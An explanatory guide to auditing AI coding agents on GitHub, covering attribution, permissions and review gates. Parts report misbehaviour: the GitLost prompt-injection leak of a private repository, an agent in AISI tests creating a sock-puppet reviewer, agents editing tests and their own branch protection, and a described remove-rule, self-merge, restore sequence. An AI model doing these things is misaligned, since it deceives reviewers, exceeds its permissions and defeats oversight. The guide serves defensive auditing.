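# Auditing autonomous AI coding agents that submit changes to GitHub repositories

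## Pull-request agents and why they are audited

A pull-request agent is an AI system that writes changes to software and submits them without a person typing the code. It usually works on GitHub, a platform where companies and volunteers keep their code in repositories, which hold a project's files and the history of every change to them. The agent submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that people can discuss, test and approve before merging it into a branch, such as the one used for software releases. Some agents also review pull requests, and some can merge them. An audit checks whether the safeguards around the agent work as the organisation running it believes they do.

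Agents started 110 million pull requests in September 2026, more than 40% of all those opened on GitHub that month, up from 17% in March. The numbers come from GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), as cited in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026). They are consistent with an earlier figure of 17 million for March, which the podcast AI & I gave in an episode with GitHub's chief operating officer. GitHub dates the acceleration to about June and mentions better models, wider agent tooling and more work running in the cloud, without saying which mattered most. Merges have kept pace, according to the developer Simon Willison, who reported from GitHub's conference in October that people and agents together were merging 220 million pull requests a month, triple the level of less than a year before (Willison, 2026, citing the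 keynote slide).

Counts from outside GitHub are much lower. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) sampled 1,990 recent public pull requests, the latest from 29 November, and found a visible sign of an agent on 17.8% of them. Part of the gap is due to private repositories, which GitHub's totals generally include and outsiders cannot see. The rest, which matters more to an auditor, arises because some agents work under a developer's own name and leave no mark, and some ways of merging remove the marks. Amplifying therefore treats its counts as minimums, and an auditor who searches a company's repositories for agents' signatures should do the same.

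Much of the research is also out of date because the change has been so fast. Many studies of agents' code use the 932,791 pull requests collected in *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), which covers five agents up to 1 August 2025. At September's rate, agents across GitHub open that many in about six hours.

### From a task to a release

Suppose an online shop wants its login page to lock an account after five wrong passwords. Somebody describes the change in an issue, a numbered note in the repository that reports a problem or asks for work, and assigns it to an agent. The request can also start elsewhere. Cognition's agent, Devin, takes tasks through the chat program Slack or a web page, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), and in autumn 2026 GitHub announced that developers could start work from a conversation in Slack or Microsoft Teams. In those cases, the fullest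 record of the request may be outside the repository.

The agent reads the request and the existing code, then creates a branch, a named line of development that leaves the main branch unchanged. It saves its edits as commits, which are snapshots of the files, each with an author, a time and a pointer to the previous snapshot. Git, the version-control system underneath GitHub, gives each commit an ID computed from its contents, so altering a commit changes its ID.

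When the agent opens the pull request, GitHub shows the line-by-line differences between its branch and the main branch, along with the agent's description of what it did. The new pull request can also trigger workflows, the automated jobs that GitHub Actions runs when something happens in a repository. One workflow might build the shop's software and test it by trying six wrong passwords in a row. This test is a required check if the project's settings block merging until it passes. Some workflows need a secret, such as a stored password, key or token, which makes them attractive to attackers.

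Somebody then reviews the change. In an example that Li and colleagues reproduce, a person commented on a pull request by GitHub's own agent, Copilot, and the agent replied with a further commit. This routine exchange changes the head commit, the latest revision in the pull request. Any earlier approval or test result then applies to an older version of the code than the one the project would merge, so an auditor needs to know which commit each approval refers to.

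A non-author approval is an approval from an account other than the one that opened the pull request. Administrators can require one or more through branch protection, the GitHub settings (including the newer "rulesets") that set the conditions for changing a branch. These approvals and the required checks together form the review gate. Once the change passes, a person or an automated process merges it. The shop may release it within minutes, or it may wait, tag a chosen commit with a fixed name such as v1.2.3, and build the release from that commit.

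The pull request thus serves several purposes, and audits have come to depend on this. In *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, Treude and Baltes (2026) identify five: integrating changes, reviewing them, recording the reasons for them, recording who proposed and approved them, and letting outsiders contribute. They reviewed 50 documents from vendors, maintainers and the press, and found several proposals to move the reviewing and the reasons into conversations with agents. Few projects have gone that far. One is Delta, from the code editor company Zed, to which 33 people had committed 570 changes without pull requests by 16 September 2026. If a team reviews changes in conversations with agents, a pull request with no comments may still have been carefully reviewed. The team then has to give the auditor a record of that review, because an auditor cannot credit a review without evidence that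 it happened.

### Whose account the agent uses

GitHub hosts Copilot cloud agent and limits what it can access. The agent's pull requests appear under Copilot's name. According to GitHub's documentation, each commit lists Copilot as the author and the developer who requested the work as co-author, and the commit message links to the session log. Devin also has a dedicated account. Auditors can easily find work submitted under these accounts, but establishing which people requested and approved it is harder.

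An organisation can instead run an agent inside its own GitHub Actions workflow, which is then called an agentic workflow. Willison (2025) pointed out that the autonomous form of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran this way, so public tallies of agents' pull requests badly undercounted it. GitHub's product for this, GitHub Agentic Workflows, entered technical preview on 13 February 2026. Hyrax (2026), a vendor's blog, describes a set of such agents that tidy code. One looks for functions in the wrong file, and 112 of its 142 pull requests were merged. An auditor of an agentic workflow has to read the workflow file, which determines when the agent starts and which permissions and secrets it receives, and then find out who can edit that file.

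In the remaining arrangement, which is the least visible, the agent's pull requests appear under the account of the developer who set it to work. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) explains in its description of the AIDev data that Codex, Cursor and Claude Code work this way. An auditor therefore cannot treat a person's name on a pull request as evidence that the person wrote or read the code, and the agent may have every permission the person's credentials grant.

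Claude Code appears in two of these arrangements, so an auditor who sees it on an inventory still needs to find out how each team has installed it.

### What an audit looks for

A bad change can reach a release because an outsider steered the agent, because the agent wrote unsafe code by mistake, or because the agent did something nobody had authorised. The merged lines might look the same in all three cases, but different controls (rules or mechanisms meant to prevent or detect particular failures) should have stopped each one, and each needs a different repair.

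Outsiders steer agents mainly through prompt injection, which is text that an agent reads as material for its task but obeys as an instruction. A language model receives both instructions and task material as text, and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. In a public repository, almost anyone can write an issue or a comment. GitHub warns that people can hide messages to the agent in either, and it filters out text that is invisible on the page, such as HTML comments. The filter does not remove visible instructions, such as one placed in a believable bug report.

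An agent can write unsafe code without an attacker influencing it. In the shop's example, the agent might count wrong passwords in the visitor's browser, where anybody can reset the counter. A test that really enters six wrong passwords would still pass. GitHub's documentation lists passwords written into the code and insecure dependencies (outside packages the software relies on) among the likely faults, and by default Copilot cloud agent scans its own work for such faults before it finishes. Scanners are good at finding faults with a recognisable pattern, but the browser counter is a design mistake, and finding it probably takes a reviewer who asks what the lock is meant to prevent.

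Unauthorised action covers anything outside what the agent's task and its owner allow. A dull version would be an agent that cannot get a test to pass and edits the test. A spectacular one took place between 25 and 28 July 2026, during hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. Willison quotes the institute's report: in 19 instances, across 122 attempts at two challenges, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet. In the most serious, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model opened a malicious pull request on a real open-source project, which it seems to have mistaken for part of the exercise, and then created a second account that posed as an independent reviewer and endorsed the code. The attempt failed, and the institute knows of no real-world harm. Its staff had switched off the developer's filters against hacking and given the agents internet access on purpose, so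 the episode is poor evidence of how often an ordinary coding agent would do this. It is better evidence about reviews. GitHub counts accounts, and two accounts need not be two people. (An outsider's endorsement does not satisfy GitHub's required approvals, which must come from accounts with write access. The fake reviewer could only work on the maintainers' judgement.)

### The yardsticks

Under separation of duties, an auditing rule that predates software, no one person may both make a change and approve it. Agents blur this separation because a developer can ask an agent with its own account for a change and then approve the result. The record will show an author and a different approver, although only one person took part. GitHub blocks this for Copilot cloud agent by refusing the requester's approval, but other agents may have no such block.

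In practice, review is often looser than the rule requires. Amplifying examined 268 agent pull requests merged from 30 July to 28 August 2026 in public repositories that either belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars (GitHub's bookmarks). A human other than the author had reviewed 44% of them. The sample is small, and it would not include reviews done outside GitHub. Whether the other 56% broke a rule depends on which rule applied, and the two that auditors of these agents are most likely to encounter have different requirements.

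SOC 2 is a framework from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). An independent accountant examines a service company's controls and writes a report that the company can show its customers. Criterion CC8.1 covers change management. Under it, an organisation authorises and designs changes to its software, among other things, then "documents, tests, approves, and implements" them (Kirkpatrick, *SOC 2 Academy*, 2019). That wording is still current. EY (2022) reported that the AICPA's revision that year left the criteria unchanged and altered only the accompanying "points of focus", which are guidance on what a good process contains. arc42's *SOC 2* notes that a July 2025 update changed only the criteria for describing a company's system. The points of focus that Hicomply, a compliance vendor, lists for CC8.1 include authorising a change before anyone develops it.

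CC8.1 does not prescribe review by two people, so a company does not fail the criterion merely because it lets a single developer approve an agent's work. It has a problem if its own policy requires a second reviewer and the merge records show none, which is why the auditor reads the policy first. Compliance is more arguable when an agent writes a change and an automated rule merges it, because the company will have to explain in what sense anybody approved it.

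SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is an open specification for protecting software on its way from author to user, and it is much more exact. SLSA's *Source*, the part about how code enters a repository, has four levels:

| Level | What the organisation must do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the source in a version-control system |
| 2 | Preserve the history, with tamper-resistant records of who changed what and when |
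| 3 | Enforce its own rules on protected branches by technical means |
| 4 | Have two trusted persons agree to every change to a protected branch before it goes in |

A trusted person is defined as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. Level 4 allows either an uploader and a reviewer who are different trusted persons, or two different reviewers. Their agreement must cover the final revision, so any commit added during the review must also be reviewed. The agreement applies only to the branch shown to the reviewers.

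Read literally, the rule requires two human reviewers for a pull request from Copilot, because Copilot is not a human and so cannot be the trusted uploader. If a developer launches Claude Code and the same change is submitted under the developer's name, one other reviewer is enough, even though the developer may never have read the change. An auditor who cares about the rule's purpose will ask in both cases which two people read the code.

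SLSA lets an organisation permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from the two-person rule, and gives Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies, as an example. The robot must act in explicitly defined contexts, and no one person may be able to influence its identity or codebase. The case for exempting a coding agent that reads issues is weak, because one person's text can change what the agent writes, and the rule exists to prevent that kind of unilateral influence. A company could still argue that its agent qualifies, since the definition mentions only identity and codebase, and no single employee can alter the model or the program around it.

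SLSA also requires controls to operate continuously. If an administrator switches a control off for an afternoon, the organisation can claim that control only from a new starting revision onwards, so a screenshot of today's settings does not prove that the control was in place last spring. But SLSA is voluntary, and many companies have never claimed Level 4. Before reporting the absence of a second reviewer as a finding, which is a documented gap between what a control should do and what the auditor observed, the auditor needs to establish which standard or internal policy the organisation undertook to meet.

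## Listing the agents and setting the scope

Once the auditor knows which policy or standard applies, they need to find the agents it covers. Before starting that search, they should ask the organisation to stop deleting its agents' session transcripts, because evidence may already be disappearing. A transcript is the saved record of a working session, including the instructions the agent received and the commands it ran. When an agent runs on a developer's own machine, the transcript may be the only sign that it took part, and Claude Code deletes its transcripts after about 30 days.

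*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) covers merges from 21 July to 16 October 2026 at Bashi AI, a London startup preparing for a SOC 2 audit. Manji, the company's technical lead, had only accounts and markers as evidence for about the first eight weeks, because the surviving transcripts began on 14 September. The transcripts also came from a single machine, so Manji could not check whether agents had submitted the other engineers' approvals.

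The request should go to every developer, including those who say they don't use agents, and should also cover the agents' notes and hand-off files. Auditors should store the copies where neither the developers nor their agents can edit them. Few people should be able to read them, because developers paste passwords and customer data into prompts.

### Where agents turn up

GitHub Apps are the easiest place to start. An app is a program with its own identity on GitHub, and an organisation's owners can see every app installed in the organisation. The list includes vendors' agents such as Devin, but not agents that act through a person's account. An auditor can also overlook an agent inside an app whose name doesn't suggest it contains one. On 27 October GitHub (2026) announced a public preview that lets an organisation's apps send requests to Copilot without a signed-in user, so an internal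 tool that used to post build results may now use a language model. Owners can review which apps have this access, and GitHub's AI usage reports identify their requests in the `app_client_id` field.

Agents that use personal access tokens are harder to list. A token takes the place of a password and lets a program act as the person who created the token. Owners can list the newer "fine-grained" tokens that can access the organisation's repositories, but not the older "classic" tokens. Even a complete list would show only each token's owner and what it can access, so the auditor has to ask the owner which program uses it. Deploy keys, each attached to one repository, appear in that repository's settings. A program with a writable deploy key can push commits but cannot open a pull request, so counts of pull requests may miss an agent that relies on one.

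To find agentic workflows, the auditor searches the repositories' workflow files for the names of known agents. This search misses workflows that start an agent through a script or call a shared workflow in a repository outside the search. A stored secret with a model vendor's name in it is a good clue to both.

Agents that run on developers' machines leave the fewest traces. In *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) compiled a table of file names, commit addresses, branch prefixes and labels for each agent, including instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md` and the branch prefix `codex/`. They counted the matches in October 2025 and expected the conventions to change often, so an auditor should check the table against the vendors' current documentation.

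A configuration file proves only that somebody once set the agent up. *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (2026) reports commits with an AI co-author in 3,392 of the 4,738 repositories that had such files. In the remaining 28%, developers might have stopped using the agent, or might be using it without a co-author marker. An agent can also be in use where the repository has no configuration file, because a developer can keep the configuration in a home folder. Invoices are a useful cross-check. If a company pays for forty seats of a coding agent but its repositories contain only three `CLAUDE.md` files, the agent is probably on more machines than the files suggest.

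### GitHub's enterprise controls

On GitHub's enterprise plans, administrators can see and restrict hosted agents from a settings page called AI Controls. According to GitHub's *Enterprise AI Controls & agent control plane now generally available* (2026), each entry in the audit log has an `actor_is_agent` field and fields for the user the agent acted for. An `agent_session.task` event records when a session starts, finishes or fails. GitHub's *Discover and manage agent activity with new session filters* (2026) describes filters, added in March, that let administrators search sessions by repository and by the person who started them. The session list covers only the last 24 hours, so an auditor reviewing a quarter's activity needs the audit log.

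The policies on the same page have some traps, which GitHub's *Agent management for enterprises* documents:

- Switching off Copilot cloud agent does not switch off the third-party agents that GitHub hosts, such as Claude and Codex. Administrators have to configure each type separately.
- An enterprise can enable cloud agent for all organisations with a certain property, such as a compliance tier. GitHub evaluates the property once, when an administrator sets the policy. An organisation that later moves to a stricter tier keeps the agent.
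- Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers are connectors through which an agent calls a tool or reads a data source. A company's private registry of approved servers applies to Copilot's command-line tool and to code editors, but not to cloud agents, whose servers come from repository settings or custom-agent profiles.

In August, GitHub (2026) announced that one policy would replace the separate ones for cloud agent and for Copilot Chat on its website and mobile app. The change would take effect no earlier than 28 September, and the combined product would be on by default. An auditor should therefore check the current setting rather than rely on what administrators decided in the spring.

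GitHub says that agents running in the Visual Studio Code editor are not managed through GitHub, although owners can separately disable "agent mode" in Copilot's editor chat. KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming* reports that GitHub narrowed this gap in mid-November with two controls. Administrators can now require that Copilot's MCP servers, skills and other add-ons come only from plugins (packaged extensions) or from settings the company manages. Limiting where the plugins come from requires another setting, `strictKnownMarketplaces`. Companies that create and manage their employees' GitHub accounts can also stream Copilot's prompts, responses and tool calls to Microsoft Agent 365, from the main code editors as well as the cloud. Both controls are off by default and apply to Copilot, so they do not cover a developer who runs Claude Code in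 a terminal.

Owners can prevent apps from being added without their knowledge. Burnison (2025), in *December ‘25 enterprise roundup*, mentions a setting that stops repository administrators from installing GitHub Apps on their own.

### Attributing a change to an agent

Many agents sign their commits with a trailer, a line at the end of the commit message such as "Co-authored-by: Claude". The signature is reliable when it is there. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) describes a hand check of 500 commits that a search for agents' names had found, and all 500 were correct. (The search has to ignore capital letters, because agents spell the trailer differently.)

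The absence of an agent's signature on a commit is weak evidence that a person wrote it. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a mathematics project in which language-model sessions produced all 2,778 commits, but only 788 (28.4%) named an agent as author or co-author. Early on, the agents ran in developers' terminals and used the Git credentials they found there, so their commits were recorded under people's names. Manji likewise found that markers at Bashi AI depended on the workflow rather than on who wrote the code.

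Settings also make attribution less reliable. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that Claude Code users can replace its attribution with any text and that Cursor users can turn its trailer off. Visual Studio Code changed its default for naming Copilot as co-author in three consecutive releases, so a jump in the number of Copilot trailers could come from a software update.

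Searching only for bot names can miss most of an agent's commits. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) combined detection methods and found 850,157 Claude Code commits. A search for the bot's account recovered only 3.3% of them. They also compared their commits with the pull requests in AIDev and found nearly separate populations of agents. Codex was the largest agent by pull requests but almost absent from commits, and the reverse was true of Claude Code. An auditor who searches only commits or only pull requests could therefore miss a company's main agent.

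Software that guesses authorship from the change itself cannot make up for missing signatures. Horikawa and colleagues removed the signatures from commits in 1,226 repositories and trained detectors to recognise the agents' work, which they did mostly from long messages and large changes. Only a third of the commits that the best detector flagged had carried an agent's signature, compared with 5.9% of all commits in the test. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been unsigned agent work, since the researchers had to count every commit without a recognised signature as human. A detector might help auditors choose which commits to ask about, but its score is not evidence that an agent wrote a particular commit.

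Session records are better evidence of whether an agent approved or merged a pull request. Manji searched the transcripts for commands that did either, then paired each command with the event GitHub recorded afterwards. It allowed up to ten minutes between the two for direct commands and up to four hours for scripts that wait for tests. A hand check of 30 pairs confirmed 29, and in the other, a later agent command had done the merge. This shows that an agent issued the command, but not who decided that it should.

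Interviews come last, when the auditor has specific pull requests to ask about. Developers should answer questions about their own work, not their colleagues'. Manji asked two engineers to rate out of five how well they knew when an agent had prepared a pull request opened from someone else's account, and they answered two and three. A question like "How did you make this change, and where is the session?" will probably get a more useful answer than one about general habits.

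The auditor then sorts each change into one of three groups, which Manji's study also used: explicit, where a marker names an agent; inferred, where session records or the account's usual pattern suggest one; and unmarked. The auditor should record the reason for each inference and should not label the unmarked group "human".

### The agent record

The inventory needs a separate record for each way an agent is set up. At Bashi AI, one Claude Code session merged changes and another submitted approvals, both through the technical lead's account. A single "Claude Code" entry would have hidden this arrangement, which matters a great deal to separation of duties.

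For the online shop, the record of an agentic workflow might look like this:

| Field | Example entry | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Lead developer, login team | Is this a person who can answer questions about it? |
| Identity | `github-actions[bot]` | Do other workflows use the same name? |
| Trigger | A team member labels an issue "agent" | Who can write the issue's text? |
| Repositories | The login service and a shared library | Where can it work, as well as where has it worked? |
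| Model | Name and version in the workflow file | Can the vendor change the model without notice? |
| Plugins and tool servers | One MCP server that reads support tickets | Who approved it, and who runs it? |
| Instruction files | `AGENTS.md`, `CLAUDE.md` | Are there others outside the repository? |
| Who may change its settings | Anyone who can merge a change to the workflow file | Does that include the agent? |

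The last question matters because agent sessions at Bashi AI used the lead's credentials to change the branch protection they were working under. Each entry also needs a date, since a model or plugin can change during the audit period.

### The scope statement

The shop's auditor could ask, "From 1 July to 30 September 2026, did every change that reached the main branch of the login and payment repositories have the approval and tests that company policy requires?" An audit can't answer a question as broad as "Are our coding agents safe?" The auditor's question covers every change, not just those made by agents, because selecting only signed agent work would carry the undercounting described above into the results. It is safer to include all changes and record agent involvement in an extra column, which also lets the auditor compare changes with and without recorded agent involvement.

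The population of changes to audit should come from the branch's commit history, because a commit can reach main without a pull request. Manji compared the history with the pull requests and found seven direct commits, all from the repository's first two days. It also helps to fix the population at a point in time. Horikawa and colleagues recorded each branch's latest commit and when they retrieved it, so that others could start from the same history.

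An organisation may prefer an audit period that begins just after it tightened its rules. This is legitimate if the scope statement gives the reason, but the auditor should still ask what happened in the week before the change. If transcripts survive for only part of the period, the auditor should keep the full period and state which part lacks transcripts.

An auditor chooses which branches to cover by following the code to its release. Manji expects a SOC 2 auditor to test the changes that reached production, which would leave out merges between working branches. Agents at Bashi AI also made some merges between working branches, where branch protection did not apply. An auditor can exclude such branches if the scope statement names them and the combined change is reviewed before it enters main.

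Manji also matches the questions an auditor would ask with the GitHub records that answer them. With the agents' own records added, the requests come to:

- every review, with its account, state, time and the commit it refers to;
- every run of the required checks, including reruns, with start and finish times;
- each merge, with its account, time and destination branch;
- current branch protection, and a dated history of changes to it, which the settings page does not provide;
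- the transcripts, the written instructions that started each session, and any record of who decided to accept a change.

Raw exports are better than screenshots, and read-only access is better still, because the auditor can collect the records without relying on the team being audited.

The auditor also has to decide how many repositories to cover. Auditing all of them avoids arguments about selection and catches the forgotten ones, and for mechanical tests it takes little work. Manji estimates that checking approvals and tests on 786 pull requests takes about a thousand automated requests to GitHub. Reading code and interviewing developers take far more work, so for these it makes sense to choose repositories by how much harm a bad merge could do, starting with those where it could expose customers' data, move money or alter a release. The potential harm is not always obvious from a repository's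 purpose. A neglected repository of build scripts may hold a production password, or a workflow that forty other repositories call, and the auditor needs the inventory to notice this. Auditing a few repositories drawn at random from the remainder would test whether the ranking was right. The auditor should report the results of this random sample separately, because a failure rate from the most sensitive repositories does not represent the whole company.

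## Checking what each agent can access and change

After completing the inventory, the auditor works out what each agent's identity lets it do and compares this with what the agent's task needs. The auditor records the comparison in a table of six permissions: reading, writing, approving, merging, running and administering. Running means causing code to execute, usually by starting a workflow, and administering means changing settings such as branch protection.

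Auditors should first list what the agent needs, with the help of its owner, because people can find a reason for almost any permission once they see that the agent has it. Auditors should then use the live settings (the app's installation page, the token's settings or the workflow file) to record what the agent can do. A vendor's setup guide lists the permissions the vendor asked for, which may not be the ones an administrator granted.

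### A worked table

The online shop's inventory lists an agentic workflow that writes changes for the login service and a shared library. GitHub gives every workflow job a built-in token, `GITHUB_TOKEN`. According to GitHub's documentation, this token works only in the repository that contains the workflow, so the agent must be using another credential to reach the library. Suppose that credential comes from a GitHub App that the lead developer created and installed on all twelve of the shop's repositories. The shop also has a review agent, which comments on the login service's pull requests from a separate workflow and has only the built-in token.

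| Action | Login agent can | Login agent needs | Review agent can | Review agent needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | All 12 repositories | Login service, shared library | Login service | Login service |
| Write | Any unprotected branch in all 12 | New branches in those two | Comments, but no code | Comments |
| Approve | Any pull request except its own | Nothing | The same, if a setting allows it | Nothing |
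| Merge | Anything that passes the review gate | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Run | Every workflow that a push starts, including one with a payment key | The login tests | Commands in its own job | Commands in its own job |
| Administer | Branch protection | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The access in the last row is the most serious because it lets an agent get around the limit in the merge row. The login agent could remove the rule that requires an approval, merge its own change and restore the rule a minute later. The settings page would look normal the next day. An agent may do this without any attacker involved, just to finish a task, and the agents at Bashi AI did change their own rules.

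Apps often have the "administration" permission because GitHub doesn't offer a separate one for branch protection rules. Aviator's *GitHub App permissions*, a help page for an app that queues and merges pull requests, explains that app developers can choose only from broad permissions like this one. Read and write access are still distinct. An older GitHub reference lists viewing a branch's protection as a read request and changing or deleting it as a write request. If the shop's app only has to check which rules apply, read access is enough.

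The problem in the read row is easier to fix. An owner can limit the app's installation to the two repositories it works in. The program that requests a token can limit the token's access further by using the request's optional fields for repositories and permissions, according to a copy of the API reference from actions-cool.

### Permissions that allow more than their names suggest

An administrator cannot let an app open pull requests without also letting it approve them, because both actions require write access to "Pull requests". GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull request reviews* lists this permission as a requirement for submitting a review, which can be an approval. GitHub refuses an approval from the account that opened the pull request, but two agents with separate accounts could approve each other's work. Whether those approvals count towards a merge depends on the branch's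 rules.

One setting controls whether workflows can use the built-in token to create and approve pull requests, so a team that turns the setting on to let one workflow open pull requests may also allow another workflow to approve them.

Typo's *GitHub App permissions details*, another vendor's help page, also lists merges under the "Contents" permission, along with commits, branches and releases. An agent that pushes its own branch with an app's token needs write access to "Contents", so only the target branch's rules prevent it from merging. It may also be able to publish a release. The auditor will rarely be able to fill in the approve and merge rows from the app's permission list alone.

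Editing workflow files requires a separate "Workflows" permission. Most coding tasks do not need it, and an agent that has it can change the automated jobs that test its work.

### What each kind of token allows

The agent's credential determines how far a mistake or an attack can spread and how long a stolen copy stays useful.

| Credential | Where it works | Lifetime | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
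| App installation token | Repositories where an owner installed the app | One hour | No permissions until an owner grants them |
| Fine-grained personal token | One user's or organisation's repositories, or a selection of them | Up to 366 days under the default organisation policy | Read access to public repositories |
| Classic personal token | Every repository its owner can reach, within the scopes chosen | No required expiry | The scopes its creator selects |
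| `GITHUB_TOKEN` | The repository containing the workflow | Until the job ends, with a maximum of 6 hours on GitHub's machines and 24 on a company's own | A permissive or restricted set, as administrators choose |

An app can act as itself or on behalf of a user. When it acts for a user, GitHub allows only what both the app and the user are permitted to do. When it acts as itself, using an installation token, only the app's permissions count. A developer who can read a repository but not write to it might then be able to change it by asking the agent. The auditor should record which kind of token the app uses and who can give it work.

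An app's developer can request more permissions at any time after installation, but the old permissions remain in force until the account's owner accepts the new ones. The auditor should therefore read the permissions on the organisation's installation page, not those on the app's registration.

People tend to choose convenience when they create personal tokens. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* includes a ready-made form for a token that updates code and opens pull requests. The form also selects permission to edit workflow files, though its description advises removing that permission if the user doesn't need it. An agent's token may therefore have write access to workflows only because nobody edited the form. Organisation owners can require approval for fine-grained tokens, but GitHub automatically approves an owner's own request, so nobody else has to review the tokens of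 the people with the most access.

Classic tokens are worse for agents because nobody can restrict them to particular repositories. GitHub deletes a classic token after a year without use, but a busy agent will use its token more often than that. Owners can block classic tokens from accessing the organisation. They can also limit token lifetimes, but according to GitHub's *Setting a personal access token policy for your organization*, a new limit does not revoke existing tokens. GitHub blocks members' tokens that exceed the limit from accessing the organisation, but those tokens still work elsewhere.

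The auditor reads the `permissions` lines in the workflow file to see what `GITHUB_TOKEN` can access. If there are none, the token gets either the permissive or the restricted default. According to GitHub's documentation page *Permissions for the GITHUB_TOKEN*, the permissive default gives read and write access to code, issues, pull requests and packages, while the restricted default gives read access to code and packages and no access to issues or pull requests. Repositories inherit the restricted default if their enterprise or organisation chooses it. The setup step in each job's log lists the permissions the token had for that job.

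Auditors should look for workflows that use a personal token in place of `GITHUB_TOKEN`. Most actions taken with `GITHUB_TOKEN` do not start further workflows. This restriction prevents endless loops, but it can also keep tests from starting when an agent pushes a commit. Teams may get around it by giving the workflow a personal token, which could last a year, while `GITHUB_TOKEN` expires within hours.

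### Copilot cloud agent as a comparison

GitHub documents the limits on Copilot cloud agent in detail and enforces them itself, so they are a convenient standard for judging other agents. In April 2026, GitHub listed these among them:

- Only people with write access to the repository can set the agent to work, and it never receives comments from anyone else.
- It can push to one branch. This is normally a new branch with a name starting `copilot/`, but if somebody mentions the agent on an existing pull request, it is that pull request's branch.
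- It can make simple pushes but cannot run `git push` or other Git commands directly.
- It opens pull requests as drafts, and cannot mark them as ready, approve them or merge them.

Claude Code running on a developer's laptop with a classic personal access token may have none of Copilot's restrictions. A company does not have to copy those restrictions for every agent, but the auditor can ask what other control serves the same purpose as each missing restriction.

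Even when there are limits on who can start the agent, it can still read text from outsiders, because a developer can assign it an issue that an outsider wrote. The one branch the agent can change may also belong to a colleague, who might not expect new commits on it.

Copilot's internet access goes through a firewall. According to GitHub, the firewall by default lets the agent reach the GitHub hosts it needs and a recommended list of other hosts, including the package registries for common programming languages and operating systems. When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request with the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. An auditor can search old pull requests for these warnings.

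The firewall has considerable gaps. It covers only processes that the agent starts through its command-line tool, not MCP servers or the setup steps that a team configures to prepare the agent's machine. It works only inside the GitHub Actions environment, and GitHub acknowledges that a sophisticated attack may bypass it.

A repository administrator can switch the firewall off or add addresses to the allowlist unless the organisation's owners prevent it. Allowing a domain also allows all its subdomains, so an entry for a cloud-storage provider might let the agent connect to storage belonging to any of the provider's customers. The auditor has to read each repository's list because the organisation's page shows only some of the settings.

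Several changes since April affect the comparison. The firewall settings now have a separate section for Copilot code review, the agent that comments on pull requests, so a strict setting for one agent does not show that the other is restricted. In September, GitHub (2026) announced that code review can use shell tools to check changes. A reviewing agent that runs commands needs its own entry in the permission table, even if it never writes code.

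In October, GitHub (2026) introduced projects in the Copilot app. A user describes a goal and adds material such as repositories or Slack threads. Copilot then runs as many agents as it needs and returns the results, including pull requests. An auditor should list the repositories and tools that each project can use, because the limits on Copilot's cloud agent may not apply to everything in a project.

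### Code that runs before anyone reads it

Branch protection controls merging, but a pull request's code can run before it is merged. Suppose the login agent edits a helper file that the tests load. When the agent opens a pull request, the test workflow downloads its branch and runs the tests, including the edited helper file. If the workflow supplies a database password, the new code can read it and send it elsewhere before anyone reviews the change.

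GitHub limits this risk for pull requests from forks, which are copies of a repository under another account. Workflows triggered by these pull requests ordinarily get no secrets and a read-only token. But a coding agent usually pushes to a branch inside the repository, where these limits don't apply. The limits also don't apply to workflows that use the `pull_request_target` trigger, which can have secrets and write access even when the pull request comes from a fork. Such a workflow is dangerous if it runs the fork's code.

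As an extra safeguard, GitHub treats Copilot cloud agent like an outside contributor, so its pull requests start no workflows until a person with write access clicks "Approve and run workflows". In March 2026, GitHub began letting repository administrators turn off this requirement to get test results sooner (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, which uses cloud agent's earlier name). Approval was still required by default in late August, according to GitHub's documentation.

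When the option to skip approval is on, whatever Copilot pushes can run immediately. GitHub warns that unreviewed code may then gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets. Skipping approval is reasonable if the workflows that run on pull requests have no secrets and a read-only token, but not if one of them holds a key that can deploy software. For each repository, the auditor should therefore record whether approval is required, which secrets the pull-request workflows receive, and what their tokens can do.

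Where workflow runs require approval, an approval doesn't show that the person reviewed the changes. GitHub advises people to inspect the changes before approving, especially any under `.github/workflows/`, where a new or altered file may take effect before the merge. The auditor could ask the people who approved a few recent runs what they looked at.

This pause applies to Copilot. When an agent pushes with a developer's token, GitHub sees the developer's push and starts the workflows without asking.

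### Private data that agents made public

Read access is easy to underrate in a permission table because it changes nothing. Levi's *GitLost*, published by the security company Noma Security on 6 July 2026, demonstrates the harm it can do. It describes a workflow built with GitHub Agentic Workflows that started when somebody assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and body and could comment in reply. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

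Levi wrote an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive who had just met a customer. After an automation assigned the issue, the agent fetched the README file from a private repository and posted its contents in a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against this, but Levi got past them by varying the wording. An attacker would not have needed an account in the organisation or any programming skill.

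Levi calls this a critical vulnerability in the product, whereas Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes it to a misconfigured workflow. Both descriptions are partly right. The attack was a prompt injection, and The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported the researchers' view that no code fix was possible. But the leak also required someone to give private repository access to a workflow that responds to strangers. `GITHUB_TOKEN` cannot provide that access, so the configuration presumably included a broader credential. An auditor can find such a credential without knowing the attack's wording. The repositories in the published evidence were the researchers' own, so the case shows that the leak is possible but not that anyone has been harmed by it.

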